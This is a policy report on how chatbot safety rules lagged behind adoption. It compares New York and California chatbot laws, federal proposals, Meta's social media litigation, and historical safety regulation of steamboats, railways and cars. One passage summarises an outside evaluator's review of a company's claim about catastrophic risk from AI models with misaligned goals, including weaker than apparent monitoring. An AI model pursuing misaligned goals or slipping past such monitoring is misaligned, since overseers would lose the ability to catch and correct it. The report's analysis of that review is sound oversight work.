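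The survey shows that many specialists take competitive pressure seriously, but it is weak evidence that competition makes chatbots less safe. It defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of companies or states releasing unsafe systems. So the experts judged how bad the results of such a race would be, not whether it was happening or investors were causing it.

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and his co-authors note that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do. The experts ranked overreliance and unsafe use, the risk closest to most chatbot injuries, only 20th in severity, although it was the eighth most common choice when they named their top three concerns.

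The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, addresses speed more directly. It warns that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results don't reliably predict what happens in real use. The report reviews existing research, so it supports the critics' argument but adds no new measurements of chatbot companies.

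The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades the companies themselves. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies in six areas, including current harms, plans for catastrophic risks and information sharing. No company got an overall grade above C+. Because information sharing counts toward the grade, a company can raise its grade by publishing more about a chatbot without making the chatbot safer, and a careful company that publishes little will look worse than it is. Openness is still worth rewarding, because outsiders can't check a secret safety plan.

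In October 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned goals. METR had access to evidence that the public didn't. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

If METR is right, the risk will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too. This is close to what critics describe, technology outpacing protection, and it would be happening at Anthropic, a company with a strong reputation for caution. Material missing from the public version of Anthropic's report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. The review concerned misaligned models, though, so it provides little evidence of how Claude treats a lonely or suicidal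 user.

### What outside testers still can't see

Mock's group tested the models through the interface that software developers use, which lacks some of the protections in a finished app. Companies also keep secret many of the instructions they give chatbots for teenage users, so the group had to write its own, based on principles OpenAI had published. The real apps could therefore be safer or less safe than the group found.

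Common Sense Media tested the real ChatGPT app but couldn't look inside it to find out why an alert never came. The law let eSafety demand staff numbers and lists of filters, but it got little information on how well the filters worked. Chub AI had no error rates for any of its tools, and Nomi had stopped recording some of its error rates.

The employee-like access that Anthropic gave METR in October could help with questions like these if evaluators used it to study distressed users as well as catastrophic risks. They would need to know which safeguards were running, how often each one failed and what happened in the conversations where it did. *Beyond Simulations* drew on 20,000 real conversations, so such research is possible when a company shares its records.

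## How long laws took to follow chatbots

New York enacted the first American law written specifically for chatbots on 9 May 2025, 29 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. California followed that October. According to JCOTS, 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. New York and California each added a stricter one that autumn. Whether this was slow depends on the starting date chosen and on whether the delay is measured to a law's passage or to its first enforcement.

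### The first two laws

New York passed its law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, as part of the state budget. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the text. A company that operates an AI companion must make reasonable efforts to detect users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer those users to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. It must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation, though it needn't do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. The attorney general can ask a court to stop violations and impose penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

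If a court counted one violation a day, a company that broke the law for a year would owe about $5.5 million. OpenAI, with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, takes in that much in an hour. The same penalty could ruin a companion app company that had raised $9 million. A court order to change the product would probably worry OpenAI more than the fine.

Article 47 may not cover ChatGPT. It applies to systems that are designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship and that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical assistance or efficiency. A lawyer for a general assistant could cite either the definition or the exemption to argue that the article does not apply.

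California's first law, SB 243, has a broader definition. According to the text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), it covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for customer service, productivity and similar purposes are exempt. The company must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including crisis referrals, and publish the details.

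SB 243 also gave extra protection to users whom the company knows to be minors. The company must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Because these duties apply only when the company knows a user is a minor, it has a reason not to ask users' ages. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

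### Fourteen months or thirty-seven

Counting the governance lag from ChatGPT's release instead of from mass use adds only about two months, because ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. It is harder to choose which event to count as the first serious harm. In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the Chai app. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and his death became widely known that October, when his mother sued Character.AI.

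New York's Article 47 took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*). The table gives the delays in completed months.

| Clock starts at | New York: enacted | New York: in force | California: signed | California: in force |
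|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | 29 | 35 | 34 | 37 |
| Report of the Belgian death, March 2023 | 25 | 31 | 30 | 33 |
| Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | 14 | 20 | 19 | 22 |
| News of his death, October 2024 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 14 |

New York enacted its law less than seven months after Sewell's death made the news, which is quick for a legislature, but more than two years after the Belgian death became public. Legislators seem to have responded to the death of an American teenager whose mother sued.

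The lag also depends on the type of chatbot. If Article 47 leaves out general assistants, New York's first rule for ChatGPT is a law passed in October 2026, which takes effect in January 2027 at the earliest. The lag for ChatGPT would then be at least 49 months instead of 35.

### Who enforces them

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce AI laws on 17 November 2026, a year after Article 47, the state's chatbot law, took effect. Her office was still building the team, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). No case under Article 47 seems to have become public by then. If none has been brought, the lag between ChatGPT's release and the law's first enforcement already exceeds 48 months.

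The lack of enforcement could also mean that companies are obeying the law, since compliance is cheap. But JCOTS warns that state attorneys general are often short of resources and have many other consumer problems to handle. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October used general consumer-protection laws, so they didn't need a chatbot statute.

Since January 2026, SB 243 has let injured users in California sue without waiting for an official to act. They still have to show that a violation injured them, and little public information will be available to help them do that. From July 2027, companies must report how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow, but not how often a chatbot failed to recognize that a user was suicidal. A high number of referrals could mean that detection works well or that many users are in distress.

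### Italy, Europe, Australia and China

Italy acted much sooner, because its data protection authority could use an existing law. In February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, the authority ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The order came before the Belgian report, so the lag measured from that report is negative. The order was binding, but it applied to only one company and enforced a general privacy law, not a safety rule made for chatbots. The authority did not issue its €5 million fine until April 2025.

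The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Since February 2025, 26 months after ChatGPT's release, the Act has prohibited AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their age. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine was due to take effect in August 2026, 44 months after the release. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the safeguards for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, by up to 16 months, though those rules have little to do with companionship.

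Australia's online safety codes have required companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from children since March 2026, a lag of 39 months. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. They included reminders after two hours of continuous use and required a human to take over if a user talked about suicide.

Italy's authority could act while other governments were still drafting laws, which suggests that a regulator with broad powers can matter more than a new law. These dates are not evidence that American states were unusually slow.

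### The stricter laws of 2026

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. If the company lets children use the chatbot, the default settings must turn off push notifications and, with some exceptions for older teenagers, memory of earlier conversations. They must also limit a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text.

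The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, flattering excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law lets it either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. This is less strict than the rule Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which is that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

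If the company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Families could then use those records to trace the harm.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A violation affecting 100,000 children could therefore cost a company up to $500 million if negligent, or $1.5 billion if intentional. Injured children and their parents can also sue.

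Companies must also pay for independent audits, with the first due by January 2029, but companies with revenue under $500 million a year are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers every specialist companion app, including the small ones that reported the fewest safeguards to Australia's regulator. It spares start-ups a heavy cost but leaves the least protected products unaudited for longest.

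Adam's Law also appears to leave a gap in protections for children. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, presumably from 1 January 2027, since California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but its own protections for children don't start until 1 July. Unless another statute fills the gap, California companies will have no specific duty to give minors break reminders for the first half of 2027. The general suicide protocol continues, and companies may well keep the reminders anyway.

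New York's second law, Article 48, prohibits twelve features in chatbots that talk to minors, including suggesting that the chatbot is human, giving personal opinions, flattering the user and encouraging secrecy (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026). The law covers general assistants, and companies must check users' ages before offering these features to adults. Each violation can cost a company up to $25,000, and a court can order it to destroy unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms trained on that data.

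The bill takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its text and *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), but in June 2027 according to the report on the attorney general's new unit. The dates may differ because New York governors often sign a bill after agreeing on amendments that the legislature passes later.

Two of the twelve prohibitions could make a chatbot worse at protecting a suicidal teenager. One stops it from using anything about the user's health or personal life that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. If a teenager mentioned suicide on Monday, the chatbot might have to ignore that on Tuesday. The other prohibits unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. Not asking about a hint of despair might therefore be legally safer, and missed hints are already the main weakness that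 Mock's group found. California's law avoids the first problem by allowing a chatbot to remember information needed for the child's safety.

### Washington's part

The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry on 11 September 2025, according to *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The inquiry ended the federal lag after 33 months under Liu's broader definition, which counts a formal review, but the lag continues under the narrower definition, which requires a binding rule.

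By August 2026 Congress had passed no chatbot law, though the House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours. Another bill, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from using AI companions and require age checks. The SAFE BOTs Act would set national rules for minors and block state laws on the same matters, so it could replace stronger state protections with weaker national ones.

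Congress has also considered blocking state AI laws without replacing them. It dropped a proposed moratorium on these laws from a 2025 budget bill after widespread opposition from states, StateScoop reports. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties have opposed such a ban, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from passing burdensome AI laws. It made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS says that several states focused on minors for that reason. The order therefore seems to have changed whom the new laws protect more than how quickly they came. Adam's Law and Article 48 do little for the many adults in the reported cases of delusion.

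### Whether money slowed the law

Critics who think investment delays safeguards can point to changes to SB 243. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after legislators made substantial changes at the request of industry representatives, including exemptions for video games and smart speakers. Both exemptions look narrow in the final text. For example, a video game's chatbot is exempt only if it can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The groups may have objected more to other changes.

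Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. It would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure the chatbots wouldn't hold sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to the Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). If that bill had taken effect on the same day as SB 243, some protections would have begun 18 months before those in Adam's Law.

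Newsom said he vetoed the bill because he worried it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. That was a reasonable reading, because no developer can guarantee what a language model will write. He may also have had economic reasons, since he has often praised California's technology industry. But the veto alone doesn't prove that investors influenced him.

Political spending links investors to lawmaking more directly. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, which had led Character.AI's large funding round, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future. This political fund had over $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour lighter, national AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. The spending shows what some investors want from lawmakers, but not that they got it, since states passed most of their chatbot laws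 after the fund began.

Some companies have supported new rules. OpenAI backed Adam's Law, saying that it combined strong protections with access to useful tools, and Anthropic backed California bills on independent AI auditors. A company might support such rules because it wants safer products, because it expects a law anyway and prefers a mild one, or because smaller rivals would find compliance harder. The last explanation fits Adam's Law poorly because it exempts small companies from audits.

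Investment plausibly weakened some proposals, but there is little evidence that it delayed the first laws. Lobbying records showing who asked for each amendment would be better evidence, especially if similar bills moved faster where companies spent less.

### The argument that lawmakers are hurrying

ITIF thinks hasty laws are the greater danger. It says each new technology prompts a reflexive effort to protect children, and that legislators are now copying social media rules that failed. It warns that nearly 100 state bills could impose conflicting duties on companies, and that complying with them would divert effort from documented dangers and cut children off from useful tools.

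ITIF would start with parents. It wants Congress to require every device to offer an optional setting that marks the user as a child. Parents would set this once, and apps and websites wouldn't have to collect identity documents. ITIF also favours better parental controls, clear standards for AI that offers professional services, more research and industry codes. It opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, restrictions on content, warning labels and bans on targeted advertising. It considers talk of chatbot "addiction" misleading and warns against making sycophancy a scapegoat.

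| Measure | ITIF | Adam's Law (California) | Article 48 (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out who is a child | Optional setting on the device | Age data from devices or app stores | At least two methods, one without official ID or preserving anonymity |
| Parental controls | For | Required | None |
| Time limits | Parents should set them | One hour at a time and two a day, unless a parent changes them | None |
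| Limits on flattery | Against | Reasonable measures against excessive praise | Prohibited |

Privacy advocates share some of these concerns. The digital rights group EFF criticises a federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, for extending parental permission to older teenagers, who can use a library or a search engine without it. EFF also expects the bill to push companies into checking ages, although the bill explicitly doesn't require them to. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that such laws could lead companies to collect more sensitive data about the children the laws are meant to protect.

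The number of bills is weak evidence of haste. Only about one in six had become law by the end of July, and JCOTS found that several states had modelled their proposals on SB 243, which makes a patchwork less likely. The two strictest laws, which came after ITIF's August report, support its argument better. New York's rule on memory differs from California's in a way that could matter in a crisis. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which raises questions about where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The apparent six-month gap in California also looks like a drafting mistake that more time might have caught.

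ITIF's advice on sycophancy is harder to accept after OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 ChatGPT update because it flattered users. Flattery is a real fault, but a vague ban on it could still be a bad remedy. If legislators wait until a tragedy and then write quickly, a law can arrive late and still be rushed.

### A duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a general duty in federal law instead of a list of prohibited features. Companies would have to take precautions in designing, building and running a chatbot to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. They would also have to test for such harm and publish the results. The group argues that, under such a law, OpenAI would probably have caught the failures in ChatGPT for Teens and would have had to fix them before launch.

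A practical advantage of a general duty over New York's list is that a company that found a new danger would have to deal with it without waiting for legislators to add a thirteenth feature. The duty would also apply to every company, which addresses Bernstein's worry that a careful company would lose users to its rivals. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the popularity of role-play apps among teenagers suggests that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards.

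The group's best example is Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Disney opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million, less than 1% of what Google had paid in its 2024 deal. New York's attorney general and others asked the bankruptcy court to require child-safety and privacy protections in any sale, because a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026). Penalties and damages have little effect on a bankrupt company, and Character.AI's early investors had taken their profit two years before. A duty to test before release would have applied earlier, while the company still had the investors' money.

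The main objection to a duty of care is uncertainty. A company can check whether it shows a break reminder every three hours, but it may not know whether its precautions were reasonable until a court decides years later. ITIF similarly objects to bills that define harm vaguely. A cautious company might exclude teenagers altogether, while a reckless one might bet that nobody would sue. Courts already apply a duty of care in negligence cases, so a statute would add most by specifying which tests a company must run and what it must publish. Adam's Law does part of this in California from July 2027. It requires a risk assessment before release but lets each company choose its own method.

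## How long safety rules took for earlier technologies

Americans had been driving cars in large numbers for about 53 years before Congress passed a general law on how safely manufacturers had to build them. New York's first chatbot law took effect 35 months after ChatGPT's release. In elapsed time, lawmakers have been unusually quick to regulate chatbots, but the public adopted them even faster. Within about two months of its release, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, roughly six times the population of the United States in 1838, when Congress first regulated steamboat boilers.

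The table uses the year of peak investment for railways and the approximate start of mass use for most other technologies. It places that start at about 70 steamboats on the western rivers, a million registered cars and 100 million Facebook users. These thresholds aren't equivalent, so differences of a few years mean little.

| Technology | Mass use or peak investment | First documented serious harm | First binding safety rule | First measured fall in harm |
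|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, United States | About 1820 | 1816 | 1838, strengthened in 1852 | 1850s |
| Railways, Britain | 1847 | 1830 | 1840 for inspection, 1889 for brakes and signals | By the 1880s, per journey |
| Cars, United States | 1913 | 1899 | 1901 for drivers, 1966 for manufacturers nationwide | 1920s per mile, 1970s in total deaths |
| Social media | 2008 | 2006 | 2017, in Germany | None established |
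| Medicines, United States | Before 1900 | Before 1900 | 1902 for vaccines, 1938 for new drugs | No reliable series |
| Recombinant DNA | First medicine sold in 1982 | None known | 1976, for federally funded laboratories | Nothing to measure |

The lag between investment and safety rules depends heavily on which rule is counted. British officials had the power to inspect new railways seven years before investment peaked, but Parliament did not require companies to fit modern brakes until 42 years after the peak.

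### Social media before regulation

Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006. The next month Megan Meier, a thirteen-year-old in Missouri, died by suicide after an adult helped deceive her with a fake profile of a boy on MySpace, a rival network. Germany passed a law in 2017 requiring large platforms to remove plainly illegal posts quickly. American states began to pass laws on children's use of social media in 2023, but courts blocked many of them on free-speech grounds.

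Part of the American delay came from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. Congress passed it in 1996, before the large social networks existed, so their investors can't have been the reason for it, but the networks later relied on it in court for decades.

Ignorance explains less of the delay, at least inside Meta. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes research by the company's own staff. Witnesses testified about a 2018 internal report that called autoplay, endless scrolling and trivial notifications "addictive-like". According to a 2019 document, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers (adults who befriend children to abuse them) were teenagers. In a 2020 presentation, staff showed fewer notifications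 leading to fewer sessions and therefore less time spent. By 2022 they had found signs of problematic use in 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week.

Meta therefore had warnings roughly eight years before a court ordered it to change its products. The public saw a large body of Meta's research only in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked it.

This history is good evidence that a company can know of a danger and leave it in place, but it doesn't show that investors were responsible. Meta made more than $18 billion in profit every year from 2018 to 2023, and other shareholders could not have forced Mark Zuckerberg to keep the features because he controlled a majority of the votes. Meta's advertising business already gave it a sufficient motive to keep them.

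Social media platforms became harder for outside researchers to study just as demand for evidence grew. Belli recalls that the companies began giving researchers access to internal data in about 2017, but no American law required them to continue. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising in 2021. Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers follow what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram.

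Facebook defended the 2021 suspensions on privacy grounds, so concealment wasn't necessarily the motive in every case. Whatever its motive, a company that controls the evidence can delay safety rules without lobbying. The EU's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal right to data for studying systemic risks.

### The trials of 2026

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube partly responsible for the depression and anxiety of a twenty-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), her lawyers avoided Section 230 by suing over the design of the apps, including infinite scroll and beauty filters, rather than over what other users had posted.

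The companies blamed abuse at home and pointed out that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. But jurors only had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether the apps had created them. About 2,000 similar suits were pending. If each led to a $6 million award, the total would be $12 billion, though many of the suits may fail.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta misled people about the safety of its apps. The jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. In August, after a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had helped create a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people. Meta said it would appeal, according to FOX Business' *New Mexico court orders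 Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*.

One of the state's experts estimated that 21% of the New Mexico children with a mental-health concern, or one in ten of all children in the state, would not have had that concern without social media. Those figures imply that nearly half of the state's children had such a concern, so the category must have been broad. He worked from a survey and adjusted for the other influences it recorded, but it is hard to tell from a survey whether Instagram made teenagers unhappy or they were already unhappy when they turned to it. Researchers face the same difficulty when they study heavy ChatGPT users.

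Meta's experts testified that no study definitively proved social media caused the harm. The judge thought their test was too narrow and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. His conclusion that Meta substantially contributed to the crisis is a legal finding, and scientists can accept the ruling and still disagree about the size of the effect.

Biedscheid refused much of what the state wanted. He limited the remedies to five years instead of fifteen. He left infinite scroll and autoplay to legislators because a ban that applied only to Meta could harm the company unreasonably and might conflict with free-speech law or Section 230. A federal children's privacy law also prevented him from ordering Meta to collect young children's data to check their ages.

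The case began with social media, but the judgment also covers chatbots. In New Mexico, Meta must prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots, and prevent adults from acting out such exchanges involving minors. The judge noted that Meta had described at length how teenagers evade its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots.

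### Meta's settlement with the states

A separate trial of claims by state attorneys general began in California on 18 August. Eight days later, Meta settled with attorneys general from across the country. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the maximum payment at $17.1 billion. About $5 billion of that depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. A judge approved the deal the day it was reached, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) reports that Meta could pay about $18 billion once a separate Texas agreement is included.

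The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the settlement's main terms. Teenagers get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent changes the settings. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes on posts and offer teenagers a feed that doesn't use their personal data to choose posts. If rivals accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows from six hours to nine.

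Meta will pay over ten years, so the maximum comes to about $1.7 billion a year, or roughly 1% of its 2024 revenue. The maximum equals around $60 for each resident of the participating states and territories, while the New Mexico jury and judge together imposed about $450 per resident. The settlement looks cheap by comparison, although Meta might still overturn the New Mexico award.

Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and infinite scroll remains. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, but Meta doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents may therefore never learn what the auditor finds. The settlement also creates an independent foundation to study teenagers' well-being with data from users who consent,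 according to CyberInsider. That restores some of the access researchers had lost, but teenagers who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't.

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, because teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". Meta would gain commercially if its rivals had to do so, but that doesn't make the point wrong. Bernstein makes a similar argument about companion chatbots, and the New Mexico judge cited it as a reason not to impose stricter age checks on Meta alone.

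### Belli's three lessons

Belli draws three lessons for chatbots from social media: outsiders need a legal right to audit companies, privacy laws should be in place before business models become hard to change, and incentives shape what users experience.

Of the lessons from earlier technologies, the case for audits applies best to chatbots. Belli compares the present arrangement with European food law, which defines safe food and has national authorities take their own samples. Chatbots need such a rule more than social media did, because researchers can collect public posts, but only the user and the company can see a private chatbot conversation. Meta's settlement shows that a company can open its raw data to an auditor under legal pressure.

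A social network might infer from someone's clicks that they own a dog or feel depressed, but a chatbot user often says so outright. Stronger privacy law could limit what a company does with that information, but it could also prevent an auditor from checking whether the chatbot responded safely. Legislators who want both privacy and outside audits therefore have to write an exception for research.

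Belli illustrates the third lesson with the "rabbit holes" that recommendation systems drew people into when companies tuned those systems for engagement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* describes a similar incentive in chatbots, where friendliness brings engagement and revenue. Within 24 hours of GPT-5's release, users who found it cold got OpenAI to partly restore the previous model. Those users wanted the warmer product themselves, and many paid a flat fee, so removing advertising would remove only part of the incentive.

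Some people object that a chatbot is a conversational tool, not a social network. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald argues in response that the business model matters more than the technology. This argument is persuasive for a free chatbot with ads, but less so for a subscription that a law firm buys to draft contracts.

The differences also affect how quickly the law can respond. A chatbot company will find Section 230 harder to use as a defence, because its own model wrote the reply. A family may also have a transcript, whereas someone harmed by years of scrolling often has to rely on statistics about other people. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasts the January 2026 chatbot settlements with the social media companies' decision to fight their cases. At the time of the settlements, Character.AI was just over three years old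 and Facebook was almost 22.

In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, Schneier (2026) thinks the stakes are higher than they were with social media, because AI will also influence how people learn, write laws and diagnose diseases. If so, a shorter delay before safety rules could still allow more damage. But this is a forecast about uses that are still spreading, and the harms to social media users are easier to document.

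### Steamboat boilers

In June 1816 a boiler on the steamboat *Washington* exploded on the Ohio River and killed several people. Owners on the western rivers liked high-pressure engines because they were light, cheap and powerful, but these engines were more dangerous when they failed. Engineers disagreed about the cause, and one popular theory was that water touching red-hot iron gave off an explosive gas.

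The US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why steamboat boilers exploded. Its experiments, published in 1836, discredited the theory that gas was the cause and drew attention to weak metal, bad safety valves and low water. The Institute also drafted a law, and Congress passed its own version in July 1838, a few months after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed more than 100 people.

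The 1838 law required a boiler inspection every six months but didn't specify what test the inspector had to perform. A careless inspector could look at a boiler, collect a five-dollar fee and sign the certificate. Steamboat explosions killed more than 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848, according to a government count made in 1848.

Congress passed a stronger law in August 1852. It required inspectors to pump water into each boiler at one and a half times its permitted working pressure, so that a weak one would leak or split without a burst of steam. It also required licences for engineers and pilots and set up a federal inspection service. Explosions killed roughly 1,150 people in the five years to 1852 and fewer than 250 in 1854–58, a fall of about 80%. Better iron may have contributed, but no comparable fall had followed the earlier, weaker law.

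Much of the delay before 1836 was due to a lack of knowledge, and most of the delay after 1838 was due to a badly designed law. The historian John G. Burke (1966) writes in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* that politics was also an obstacle, because many Americans thought the federal government had no business interfering with private property. Repeated explosions helped to change their minds. Investment seems to have mattered less, since Western steamboats were fairly cheap and belonged to many small partnerships. Their captains competed on speed, but no single owner had the wealth of a modern technology company.

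### British railways

Railways are the best historical test of the claim about investment, because the railway boom was larger relative to the economy than today's boom. Railway construction peaked in 1847 at nearly 7% of Britain's national income. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan capital expenditure for 2026 equal to a little over 2% of America's national income.

The danger of railways was public from the opening day of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, when a locomotive fatally injured William Huskisson, a former cabinet minister. In 1840 Parliament let the Board of Trade, a government department, appoint inspectors, and in 1842 it allowed the Board to postpone the opening of an unsafe line. The investment boom came after these first rules, which did not deter investors.

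The railway safety rules that took longest concerned the block system, interlocking and continuous brakes. Under the block system, signallers let only one train at a time into each section of track. Interlocking mechanically prevents them from setting conflicting points and signals. Continuous brakes act on every carriage, and the automatic kind stops both halves of a train that breaks in two. Engineers developed practical interlocking in the 1850s and an automatic air brake in 1872, so a law passed in 1847 could not have required all three inventions.

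By the 1870s these railway safety measures were understood and inspectors were recommending all of them, but Parliament required companies only to report their progress. Henry Parris's *Government and the Railways in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1965) describes inspectors who worked largely by persuasion. Officials feared that if the state chose the equipment, companies would blame it for accidents. Geoffrey Alderman's *The Railway Interest* (1973) shows that the companies also objected to the cost and had influential friends. At times more than 100 railway directors sat in the House of Commons.

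On 12 June 1889, a crew near Armagh, in Ireland, divided an overloaded excursion train on a hill. The rear carriages, which had no automatic brake, rolled back into the train behind. About 80 people died, many of them children. Eleven weeks later, Parliament gave the Board of Trade power to order the block system, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes on passenger lines.

Most large British companies had already installed much of this, so the law mainly forced the slower ones to catch up. In 1901, for the first time, no passenger in Britain died in a train accident. However, the death rate had been falling before 1889, so the law doesn't account for all of the improvement.

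The railway boom may have slowed safety because many of the lines it produced earned poor returns, and companies struggling to pay dividends had good reason to postpone buying expensive brakes. If today's data centres disappoint investors, the pressure to delay chatbot safeguards could likewise be greatest after investment dries up.

### Motor cars

Henry Bliss became the first person known to have died in an American motor accident after a taxi struck him in New York in 1899. Connecticut set a speed limit for cars in 1901, and other states followed with licences and traffic rules. These laws regulated drivers but did not restrict how manufacturers built cars.

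For decades most officials assumed that bad driving caused road deaths. In 1942 Hugh DeHaven, an American engineer, studied people who had survived falls from great heights and found that the body could withstand enormous forces if the surface it struck spread them out. The design of a car's interior could therefore determine whether its occupants survived a crash. Researchers spent much of the 1950s applying the idea to dashboards, doors and seat belts.

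*Styling vs. Safety* (Eastman, 1984) shows how car manufacturers put appearance first and directed attention towards drivers. At a Senate hearing in 1965, Robert Kennedy got General Motors to confirm that it had made $1.7 billion in profit the previous year and spent about $1 million on one line of safety research. The company's chairman replied that the $1 million covered only that part of its safety work. Anyone measuring AI companies' safety budgets faces the same problem of deciding what to count.

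The United States enacted its first general national law on car design in September 1966, after Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* and General Motors was found to have hired detectives to investigate him. A few states had begun to require seat belts earlier in the decade.

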